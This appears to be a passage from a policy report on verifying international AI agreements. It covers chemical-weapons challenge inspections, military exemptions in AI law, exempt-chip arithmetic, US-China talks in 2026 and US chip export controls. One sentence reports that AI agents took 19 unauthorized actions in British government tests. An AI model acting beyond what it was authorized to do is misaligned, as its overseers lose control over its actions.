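Article IX of the convention provides for challenge inspections when a violation is suspected. Any party can ask the OPCW to inspect any place on another party's territory, declared or not, and the other party cannot refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The suspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. It can then negotiate the site's boundary and the details of access, but must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival.

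Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, meaning agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can restrict chemical analysis to checking whether particular banned substances are present, or limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings of their choice. A host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way.

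These rules suit chemicals better than computing. A nerve agent can leave traces for days or weeks, but if the host of a data center could log off its computers, inspectors would lose the evidence. This is another reason to record the chips' activity continuously. A study of past treaties at Uppsala University (2026) found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as much as states that inspect each other. It recommends continuous monitoring of compute, with on-site inspections as a backup.

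No government has ever requested a challenge inspection, and the reasons seem to be mainly political. A request is a public accusation, and the accuser may have to reveal secret intelligence to support it. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim innocence and may retaliate with a request of its own. Governments have usually had less confrontational options. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain accused Russia of making the poison, but asked the OPCW only to help identify it. In Syria, the OPCW investigated chemical attacks through a special fact-finding mission.

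The right to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, though it is hard to measure how much. No state has made a request in nearly three decades, so the first would be diplomatically significant whatever the inspectors found. An AI agreement would probably work better with regular short-notice visits, so that an inspection didn't amount to an accusation. New START included such visits, and both sides used their quotas.

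### What inspectors learn besides compliance

In 1984 the United States proposed chemical weapons inspections that no state could refuse. When the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, American officials began to worry about Soviet inspectors entering secret US facilities. Managed access was meant to solve this problem, which the US proposal had helped to create, and the United States later backed limits on access.

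The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see this conflict as a main reason why arms control is rare. According to the summary of their argument in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access may expose weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a war. An agreement is therefore possible only if one side needs no more access than the other can safely give. New START's covers and neutron test helped because they reduced what inspectors learned about the warheads without making the warheads harder to count.

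Biological weapons are a harder case. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned them since 1975 but has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret program while it was a party to the treaty. Governments negotiated for years over an inspection protocol, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, attributes the failure partly to ordinary disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.

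He also draws on Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who explain why the technology made agreement difficult. They ask how easily inspectors can distinguish military from civilian use, and how far the technology is integrated into civilian life. A missile silo is easy to recognize and has little to do with civilian industry, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and it may be in a factory full of trade secrets. The table adds chemicals and AI data centers to these examples.

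| Technology | Is military use distinguishable? | Is it integrated into civilian life? | International inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Yes | Very little | New START, until 2020 |
| Chemicals | Partly: nerve agents have few civilian uses, but many of their ingredients have others | Deeply | Routine inspections, no challenge inspections |
| Biotechnology | With difficulty | Deeply | None |
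| AI data centers | The building is visible, but its use is not | Deeply, and increasingly | None |

Daley places AI data centers between missiles and biotechnology. A large data center is easier to find than a fermenter, but its chips may serve commercial customers, scientists, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. A monitor who checked data centers' network traffic and workloads could learn how quickly a country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work.

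If an agreement limited every training run above a certain size, inspectors would have to measure a run's size but would not need to know whether it was military. If the agreement exempted military runs, inspectors would also have to tell them apart from civilian ones, which is the hardest distinction to make with AI chips. An exemption meant to protect military secrets could therefore require inspectors to ask more questions about military work, unless they accepted the owner's word.

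### Three inspections or seven

States also have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so both sides expected some on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven.

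Daley argues that both numbers were political rather than scientific judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. More inspections would also have meant more opportunities for spying. The two sides disagreed on other matters too, including inspection procedures. They did not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspectors.

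Politics and science became mixed in one technical argument over a nuclear test ban. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but nobody knew how practical it would be to dig the cavity, contain the blast and hide the other evidence. Opponents of a ban assumed it would be easy, while supporters emphasized the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught. Daley takes this history from Nancy Gallagher's work on nuclear verification, and he expects the same dispute over the size of secret training run that monitors must be able to detect.

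### Daley's feedback loop

Daley tests his argument on a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a certain size on the chips covered by the agreement, and would let the other country monitor the run. The agreement would give warning of new systems without limiting them.

He claims that familiar verification problems would make each other worse. A state that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival's politicians and security agencies then use the doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis can make this worse, because software that detects a forbidden run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records. A series of reports on total chip use, for example, might reveal how often a laboratory runs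 experiments. The inspected state would also have to consider what future AI systems could learn from the data it hands over now.

The history of arms control supports the first two steps better than the third. Fear of spying restricted inspections in 1963 and in the chemical negotiations, and the end of New START inspections left doubt about warheads. But the United States responded to that doubt by asking for the access it already had a right to, and then withdrew access it had granted. The Chemical Weapons Convention has not followed the loop either, since states with serious suspicions have never used their strongest right of access.

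Demands for access can also fall. Before 1963, Washington had asked for about 20 inspections a year, but it lowered its demand to seven as seismology improved. START kept inspectors permanently at missile assembly plants, while its successor, New START, instead required 48 hours' notice before a missile left the factory. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains that 15 years of monitoring had made the United States much more confident that it knew how many mobile missiles Russia had. Daley's loop is therefore a risk, but it isn't inevitable. It seems most likely at the beginning of an agreement, before the parties have any record of compliance, and an AI agreement would have to begin without one.

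AI could also make the loop harder to escape. A missile carries the same number of warheads until someone adds or removes some, so knowledge from past inspections stays useful for years. Under an AI agreement, monitors would have to look for smaller and smaller training runs as algorithms improved, so even a state with a perfect record might face demands for more access.

### Daley's remedies

Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else that monitoring might reveal. The monitoring body would test how much information its methods leak, including when someone combines many reports with outside information. It would limit how long it kept data, and the inspected state could check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. New START's neutron test was a simple filter, since the host operated the detector and the test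 settled only one question. A filter for AI would have to work on a continuous stream of records. Daley notes that recent research has measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but it is unknown whether a whole system could resist a hostile state. No filter can stop intelligence agencies from drawing conclusions from other sources.

He also wants experts to test claims about cheating before politicians can exploit them. The parties would agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to consider, and independent teams would repeat the tests and publish how uncertain the results were. A panel would handle methods too sensitive to publish. This process might have narrowed the argument about underground cavities, but it works only if both sides trust the panel.

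The parties could begin such tests before negotiating a treaty, in line with Baker's advice to prepare early. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas for monitoring nuclear explosions, and these ideas later went into the 1996 test-ban treaty. AI changes too quickly for that schedule, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing, which governments or unofficial groups could start separately.

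Speed also matters during enforcement, because monitors who discover a forbidden run after the developer has finished and copied the model are too late to stop it. Daley therefore calls for monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that escalate from extra inspections to the loss of market access.

He expects these measures to slow the loop but not end it, and they depend on both states wanting an agreement. If the leading country believes that even a temporary lead in AI would give it a lasting advantage, it has little reason to warn its rival about a new training run, even if monitoring technology improves.

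## AI agreements that leave military systems out

New START and the Chemical Weapons Convention gave inspectors access to military sites because the weapons were there. Governments have so far taken the opposite approach to AI. The European Union's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, and the UN's scientific panel and dialogue on AI all leave military systems out. None of them monitors compute, so these exemptions have not yet blocked any data center inspections. But negotiators like to reuse wording that other governments have already accepted, and exemptions written for product safety or human rights would leave large gaps in an agreement about chips.

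### Three exemption clauses

The AI Act sets rules for AI systems that companies sell or use in the EU. Article 2(3), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to any kind of organization, including private contractors. In the act's preamble, available as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, lawmakers justified it by citing the role of international law in defense and the EU treaty article that leaves national security to member states.

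Because of the word "exclusively", a system with both military and civilian uses stays under the act. Modulos, a company that sells compliance software, adds in *AI governance for defense and national security* that a military system comes back into scope if someone later reuses it for a civilian purpose. The boundary is less clear between national security, which the act exempts, and public security, which it does not. According to a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog, this distinction is likely to cause trouble in practice, and negotiators settled the clause only in the final stage of talks. For example, a police force and an intelligence service might use the same face recognition software on the same crowd, but only the police would have to follow the act.

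The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, adopted its AI convention in May 2024. Eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Japan and Israel, took part in the negotiations. Under Article 3, a party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, though it may choose to, and those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover matters of national defense at all (Council of Europe, 2024).

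The drafters explained both choices in a report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024). They took the defense wording from the organization's founding statute, which excludes defense from all its work. The clause therefore reflects the institution's limits and is weak evidence of what governments would accept in an agreement on military AI. The security exemption again depends on the activity, whoever carries it out. The convention covers a dual-use system insofar as its owner intends it for purposes other than national security, so one system can be partly covered and partly exempt. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticizes the security clause as a "blanket exemption". That seems a little strong, given the dual-use rule, but each state decides for itself which of its activities concern national security.

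Article 3 also exempts research and development on systems not yet made available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Because developers train a model before they release it, training, the activity that uses the most chips at once, could fall outside the convention even at a purely civilian company. The drafters expected a released system to comply in principle, including in its design and development, but a laboratory can use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it.

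The UN's exemption is the broadest and the vaguest. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarize AI research once a year, and an annual dialogue among governments and other interested groups. The preamble limits the resolution and both bodies' activities to "the non-military domain". A June draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), had applied the limit only to the resolution, so the negotiators made the exclusion more explicit. They did not define the non-military domain or provide a rule for systems with both military and civilian uses.

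This vagueness may do little harm to a panel that only reviews research. The panel could presumably write about the growth of training compute, but a chapter estimating how many chips armed forces own would invite objections. The chairs of the 2027 dialogue also have to consult governments on common priorities for AI governance, and those consultations will start with military AI excluded. The UN General Assembly has a separate resolution on AI in the military domain, so governments can discuss military AI at the UN, but separately from civilian AI.

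| Instrument | What the exemption depends on | A system with both uses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Exclusively military, defense or national security purpose | Stays covered |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3 | Activity that protects national security, or a matter of national defense | Covered for its other purposes; no specific rule for defense |
| UN panel and dialogue | Subject matter: "non-military domain" | No rule |

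None of the three exemptions depends on the facility, and those in the two binding texts apply regardless of who the user is, which would make inspection difficult. India's nuclear separation plan named the reactors under safeguards, so everyone knew which ones inspectors could enter. Purpose is much harder to observe. A data center could run a military job and then a civilian one on the same chips, and under a purpose test it would move in and out of the agreement with no visible change. A compute agreement that exempted military work would have to translate "military purposes" into a list of sites or chip serial numbers.

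*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that national laws also exclude defense and national security repeatedly across the twenty jurisdictions it covers. Governments often regulate military AI through unpublished documents, and outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist, so the study left defense out of its count. Foreign governments would have the same difficulty if they had to rely on a rival's domestic rules for its exempt chips.

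### Certifying countries for civilian AI only

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case for starting with civilian AI. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. The organization would check whether a country had adopted agreed minimum standards in its laws, and whether its regulators could enforce them. National regulators would regulate the companies. This is meant to reassure states with leading AI developers, which might fear that international inspectors would take their technology.

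The model is civil aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground planes or punish states, but the US aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines from American airports if that country's oversight falls short. China and the EU have related policies. A government that wants its airlines to fly to these markets therefore has a strong commercial reason to meet the standards.

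Under the AI version, certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Normally, each state would prefer that others bear the cost of punishing a violator. If a country risked its own certificate by continuing to trade, enforcement would become the default, and states would have to organize to avoid it. The weakness is that one very large market could leave the system and take others with it.

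To earn a certificate, a country might have to require licenses for any model whose training exceeds a threshold (Trager and colleagues give 10²⁴ FLOP as an example), any company that trains models with more than a certain amount of compute, and any data center with more than about 1,000 data-center chips. Operators of these data centers would have to account for every such chip they bought, turn away unlicensed developers, and report customers who were training the most capable models. Regulators could also look for developers who split a training run among several data centers to stay below the limit.

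Trager and colleagues define civilian AI as all AI except that built "under the direct authority of the ..." for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. This test considers both purpose and control, and it works better for training runs than the AI Act's wording does. If an army buys a commercial model and adapts it, the original training run was still civilian, and the certified regulator would have overseen it.

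They put civilian AI first mainly because companies were building the most advanced systems. In 2022 the US government invested about $3 billion in AI, while American companies invested about $47 billion. They also thought some civilian rules were already feasible, since every leading AI state was discussing domestic regulation. Arms control is slow and often fails, and they did not want civilian rules to wait for it. They still saw serious risks in military AI. They expected competition between armed forces to become much more severe than competition between companies, and thought states that were behind might have the strongest reasons to take risks. They called for work on military AI to continue in parallel, and hoped that monitoring methods developed for companies would later be useful for armed forces.

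The argument about companies still holds in 2026 but has become more complicated. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* recounts that in April, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos that it considered too dangerous for cybersecurity to release publicly. Mythos came from a private company, so the proposal by Trager and colleagues would have covered it. But a model that can break into computer systems has obvious military value. A government that wanted the next such model could order it under its own authority, and the training run would then fall outside the certified system. The definition therefore gives governments a reason to take over the projects that other countries would most like to monitor.

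Trade sanctions would do little to restrain military AI, because an army does not need to sell its models to anyone. An airline, by contrast, loses money if it cannot land abroad. A certified country could also import chips freely and pass some to its armed forces, unless its certificate forbade that. Trager and colleagues suggest that the new organization could track the location and ownership of chips, which they say might help later efforts to regulate military AI. This tracking is optional in their design, but it may be the most important part for a country with large armed forces.

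### What 2% of a million chips could do

An exemption can release a state from inspection or from the rules themselves. Paragraph 14 lifts the inspection of submarine fuel but not the ban on making weapons from it. The AI clauses release military systems from the rules. If a compute treaty copied those clauses, a government could train a model of any size in a military data center without breaking the treaty, and rivals who found out would have no grounds for complaint.

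Suppose a state owns 1 million H100-equivalents, opens 98% of them to monitoring and exempts 2% for its armed forces. Under the opening section's assumptions, each of the 20,000 exempt chips performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days. Together they could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, about 1.6 times the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B. They would pass 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the level of the most powerful systems of 2024, in about two weeks.

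To stay below 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days, the state could exempt at most about 3,200 chips (10²⁵ / (3.1 × 10²¹)), or 0.32% of its stock. A military cluster would run for longer than 90 days, which lowers the maximum. The table gives the largest permissible cluster for longer runs and other limits.

| Limit on one exempt run | Chips, if the run lasts 90 days | Chips, if the run lasts a year |
|---|---|---|
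| 10²⁴ FLOP | about 320 | about 80 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 3,200 | about 790 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | about 32,000 | about 7,900 |

An exemption of 20,000 chips would therefore stay within a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days but not over a year. If the armed forces spread those chips evenly over 40 bases, no base could do more than about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days with its 500 chips unless it worked with others over slower connections. An exemption stated as a percentage would also grow with the state's total stock, so if that stock rose from one million chips to two million, the military's share would rise from 20,000 to 40,000.

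A rival government would judge this arrangement by its weakest part, the exempt data center, where monitors have no chance of catching a forbidden run. Suppose they had a 95% chance of catching one on the monitored chips. The average across all of the state's chips would still be about 93%, but a government that planned to break the limit would use the exempt data center. High coverage therefore gives good protection against companies that break the rules on their own, since they have no access to the military's chips, but very little against the government that granted the exemption.

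The rival may know only that a military exemption exists, not how large the exempt cluster is, and might guess anything from 2% to 10% of the stock. At 10%, the exempt chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A cautious defense ministry would plan for the higher figure and ask for an exempt cluster of the same size. The first state would then have to make the same guess about its rival. Both states could comply with the agreement while their unmonitored computing grew.

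### Four ways to limit the damage

States could cap the number of exempt chips, count them without asking what they are used for, inspect them under agreed limits, or forbid the transfer of more chips into the exempt group. These remedies address different parts of the problem, and the example shows how much each would achieve.

| Remedy | Largest exempt run in 90 days | What it requires | What it leaves open |
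|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 3,200 chips | About 10²⁵ FLOP | A reliable count | Use of the chips below the cap |
| Count only | About 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but rivals know this | Serial numbers and access to check them | Size and use |
| Inspection under limits | About 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with some chance of detection | Access to secret sites or records | Whatever the host may conceal |
| Ban on transfers | About 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with little growth | Tracking of civilian chips | The chips already exempt |

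A cap is the only one of the four that directly reduces what the exempt chips can do, but it also burdens armed forces the most. They may want 20,000 chips to analyze satellite images or translate intercepted messages, neither of which involves training a large model. The same chips could also be used for such training, so a cap low enough to prevent it would also prevent much of the ordinary work. A state could offer to run some of this work in monitored data centers, but that would bring secret data closer to foreign monitors. Lowering the cap as algorithms improved would also mean asking armed forces to give up chips they already had.

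Counting exempt chips is much less intrusive, and it makes concealment harder. Suppose sales records show that a state bought 1 million chips, but monitors can find only 975,000. If the state has declared 20,000 exempt chips, it still has to explain the other 5,000. Without a declared number, it could hide those 5,000 by saying that all 25,000 missing chips were military, and nobody could contradict it. States may regard the number of exempt chips as a military secret, but they have disclosed comparable figures before. Under New START, the United States and Russia told each other how many warheads their missiles carried.

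Limited inspections would address rivals' greatest worry, which is how the chips are used. But managed access like that in the Chemical Weapons Convention would not be enough without a continuous record of what the chips did. It is still an open technical question whether anyone can verify such a record from a classified data center without learning its secrets.

A ban on transfers is aimed at the substitution that worried critics of India's nuclear deal. Without new chips, the exempt cluster would gradually fall behind. To have much effect, the ban would also have to cover rented computing time, because an army that cannot take civilian chips could still rent them. Transfers of models are harder to stop. An army could copy a civilian model and fine-tune it with less than 1% of the original training compute. Even for a model that took 10²⁷ FLOP to train, that is less than 10²⁵ FLOP, well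 within reach of the 20,000 chips.

The count should come first, since the cap and the ban on transfers both depend on it. If a government won't even say how many chips it has exempted, its rivals have to take everything else on trust. A count combined with a ban on transfers seems the most that armed forces would accept early on. This would leave the 20,000 chips in place, but both sides would have a fixed number to worry about and could negotiate a cap later.

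### Why states might accept an exemption anyway

The main argument for a military exemption is that major powers may not join an agreement without one. The nuclear-weapon states accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty on the condition that they could keep their weapons. EU lawmakers had little room to write rules for member states' armed forces because the EU treaties reserve national security to those states. The UN General Assembly adopted its resolution on the scientific panel without a vote, according to its records. Excluding military AI probably made that easier, though governments do not have to explain why they did not object.

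An exemption can also reduce the amount of unmonitored computing. If the state in the example stayed out of the agreement, all of its 1 million chips would be unmonitored. They could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, 50 times as much as the 20,000 exempt chips. Other states would also be unable to monitor its companies, which develop most of the leading models. If a major power would really refuse to sign without an exemption, a treaty that covers 98% of its chips is far better than one that covers none of them.

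Nobody can check that proviso in advance, and every government has a reason to exaggerate its reluctance. An exemption is also hard to withdraw once a treaty grants it. Paragraph 14 is more than fifty years old, and states still disagree about what it allows. The comparison also assumes that the exempt share stays at 2%. If the state can enlarge that share at will, it decides how much the agreement covers. An exemption with a fixed number of chips and an expiry date would preserve most of the benefit, because it would end unless the parties agreed to renew it.

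### The United States and China in 2026

These choices depend largely on the United States and China. The two governments had one earlier agreement on military AI, a 2024 understanding about AI in nuclear command and control. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed that the new US administration follow it with an official dialogue on rules for military AI. The talks that began in 2026 covered AI risks more broadly.

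Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and agreed to start government talks on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reported that China announced the talks as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no parallel statement. It also warned that the talks were vulnerable to disputes about access and verification because the two countries were also competing over chips and military applications. According to ChinaFile, one aim of the talks was to agree on best practices for keeping the most capable models away from non-state actors. Both governments can share that aim without revealing anything about their own armed forces.

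Xi visited Washington in September, and the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security, which could well include military ones. The Chinese statement also promised a separate memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It is not obvious which of the two arrangements would apply if a military AI system malfunctioned near Taiwan.

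*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposes a way to include military AI in talks between the two countries. A coordinating group would oversee separate subgroups for military and non-military matters, each with technical officials and industry representatives. For military AI in the physical world, the dialogue would adapt existing channels between the two defense ministries, such as their telephone link. The proposal covers incidents that have already happened or are under way, and would not reveal how many chips either side's armed forces have.

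The incident channel was still not working in mid-November, when the leaders met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result of the meeting in a television interview on 20 November. The Straits Times quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should start without a human being. The second version is considerably narrower, because a drone that chooses a target by itself makes a military decision but hardly launches a major operation. Bessent mentioned other safeguards without describing them, and announced no monitoring.

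Monitoring chips would probably not show whether either side was following this understanding, because an AI system that recommends targets does the same arithmetic whether an officer studies each recommendation or approves a hundred at once. The evidence would be in command procedures and weapons software, which are among the most closely guarded military secrets. The understanding may still be useful, because it gives officers on both sides a standard they can cite against a reckless proposal, and a visible breach would embarrass the government responsible. But neither side can use it to learn what the other is doing, and it does not limit the models that either military may train.

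Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, but in the same interview he called for American laboratories to keep their lead over China. The United States had tightened its restrictions on chips for China four days earlier. Chinese officials will probably see any American request to count their chips as part of that competition, since a count would also help the United States enforce its export controls.

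### Whether talks should aim at binding limits

On 24 November, twelve authors from the United States, China and elsewhere published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) through the Safe AI Forum, which promotes international cooperation on AI safety. The paper argues that verification would let the two countries make commitments they would otherwise avoid, because each could be more confident that the other was complying. Two of the twelve, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and José Jaime Villalobos, also worked on the 2023 proposal to certify countries for civilian AI.

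Shih and colleagues start with lessons from past cooperation between the two countries, then ask how governments can turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. In the example above, inspectors could not confirm a goal such as "Our exempt chips serve only defensive purposes," but they could use serial numbers and some access to test the claim that "Our exempt clusters contain no more than 3,200 H100-equivalents."

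Shih and colleagues divide verification into three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Presumably, oversight would include inspections like those in New START, proof would include mathematical evidence that a computation ran as declared, and infrastructure would include trusted monitoring equipment in data centers. They also discuss how the two countries could develop tools that both trust. This may be as important as the tools themselves, because neither government is likely to accept a monitoring device that the other has designed alone. The methods differ in maturity, and Shih and colleagues want more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry before anyone settles on an arrangement.

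The paper is meant to prepare for more capable systems that may need more ambitious measures. American officials and researchers disagree about how ambitious the talks should be. In September, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supported dialogue but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. His position rules out binding limits with international inspectors, however advanced the technology becomes.

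The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends something close to what Kratsios might tolerate, which it calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would manage its own risks, and the two would exchange selected information about new threats and about ways to test models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Researchers outside government could take up the less sensitive subjects. Because neither country promises to stay below a limit, the exchange can begin quickly and needs no coverage of chips or decision about military exemptions. But it would not help a government that wants to slow down and fears that its rival will not.

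Those who want more start from that fear. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued before the September summit that efforts to keep AI under control need more time above all, and that the two countries could create that time together. In July, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP) cites their letter and recommends using the dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. It says this would create "option value", because governments would have the tools ready if they later decided on limits.

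Chinese scholars have made related arguments. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) cites 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents running on American models in British government tests as a sign that these systems are hard to control. An article from CISS, the Tsinghua University center where Dong works, says China and the United States are converging on the importance of AI safety and urges their governments to move quickly. Both pieces are by academics, not negotiators, and neither commits Beijing to opening its data centers.

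The two camps disagree more about the eventual goal than about the next step. Research on verification would be worthwhile under either plan. The joint paper gives both camps something to work on but doesn't settle their disagreement. Once verification tools work, the choice between the plans becomes harder to postpone. A government could share its tests for dangerous models for years without mentioning its military data centers. To accept a limit on training, though, it would have to know what the other side's armed forces would be allowed to do and say what its own would be allowed to do.

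## US chip export controls as an existing attempt to track AI chips

Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has run export controls meant to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The US government has had to define an AI chip in law, make sellers find out who their customers are, and look for chips that were diverted. An international agreement to count chips, which the United States and China do not have, would involve much the same work, so the controls give a fair idea of how well anyone can track AI chips in practice.

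### How the law defines an AI chip

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits**

Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying the speed by the numbers' length in bits makes the results comparable. If a chip scores differently at different lengths, the highest score counts. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000.

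The 2022 rule applied only to chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia therefore designed chips for China that calculated quickly but had slower connections. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on about 2,000 H800s, one of these chips. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, BIS decided that such chips could train models nearly as well as the restricted ones, and dropped the connection test in October 2023.

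A buyer could also replace one powerful chip with several weaker ones. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that BIS added a measure called performance density to counter this. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A modern chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 200 square millimeters has a density of 20 and needs a full license. An older design with the same TPP but an area of 800 square millimeters has a density of 5, and BIS treats it more leniently. The rules also distinguish chips "designed or marketed" for data centers from others, such as gaming chips.

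| Type of chip | TPP | Performance density | Export to China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | 4,800 or more | Any | Full license, usually refused |
| Data center | 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Full license, usually refused |
| Data center | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Expedited license |
| Data center | 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Expedited license |
| Other | 4,800 or more | Any | Expedited license |

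The Trump administration later allowed case-by-case sales to China of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia says it has stopped these sales.

Any published limit gives companies a reason to design chips just below it. BIS took a year to close the gap in its definition, even though it could act alone. Under a treaty, a party that benefited from such a gap could block the change, unless the treaty let a technical body update the definition.

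### What sellers and buyers must record

Sellers need a license to ship the most advanced chips to about 45 countries. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that they also need one to ship these chips anywhere in the world if the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Sellers therefore have to find out who owns the customer.

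Foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, must investigate any design that will have more than 50 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion) and use high-bandwidth memory. But CSET notes that foundries can't work out a chip's TPP from the design files, so they depend largely on what the customer tells them. In November 2026, BIS made it harder for designers from China and dozens of other countries to rely on such assurances, and these designers now generally need BIS's approval or authorization.

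BIS introduced a monthly report at the same time that is the nearest thing to an entry in a chip registry. Suppliers must file it if they want to ship chips without a license to American-owned companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the contents: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, the product and its TPP, the quantity and the date. The list does not include serial numbers, so BIS can use the reports to add up how many chips a company received, but not to recognize one of those chips in someone else's data center.

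Export controls also do not cover chips that never leave the United States. An international registry would need to list those chips too, including the ones owned by the US military.

### The supply chain and China's own chips

Tracking can start at the factory because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, which do an AI chip's calculations. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the logic chip with data. TSMC also dominates the packaging that joins logic and memory.

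An inspector at the packaging plants could therefore count most leading AI chips before they were sold. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today, because it would be too large and complex. They add that the parties could still halt production if tracking failed.

China is the main problem for this plan because inspectors at TSMC would not see the AI chips made in Chinese factories. These factories work without EUV machines by using older equipment to print each layer in several steps, which is slower and spoils more chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. On paper, each has about four-fifths of an H100's speed, so the total would equal about 480,000 H100s. Actual output depends on how many chips work and how much memory Huawei can get. If Huawei met its target, that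 year's chips could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, roughly 40 times the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B.

China's existing stock of AI chips is also hard to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could not link 4.5 million leading AI chips to a particular company, and that it attributes 1.12 million of these to China.

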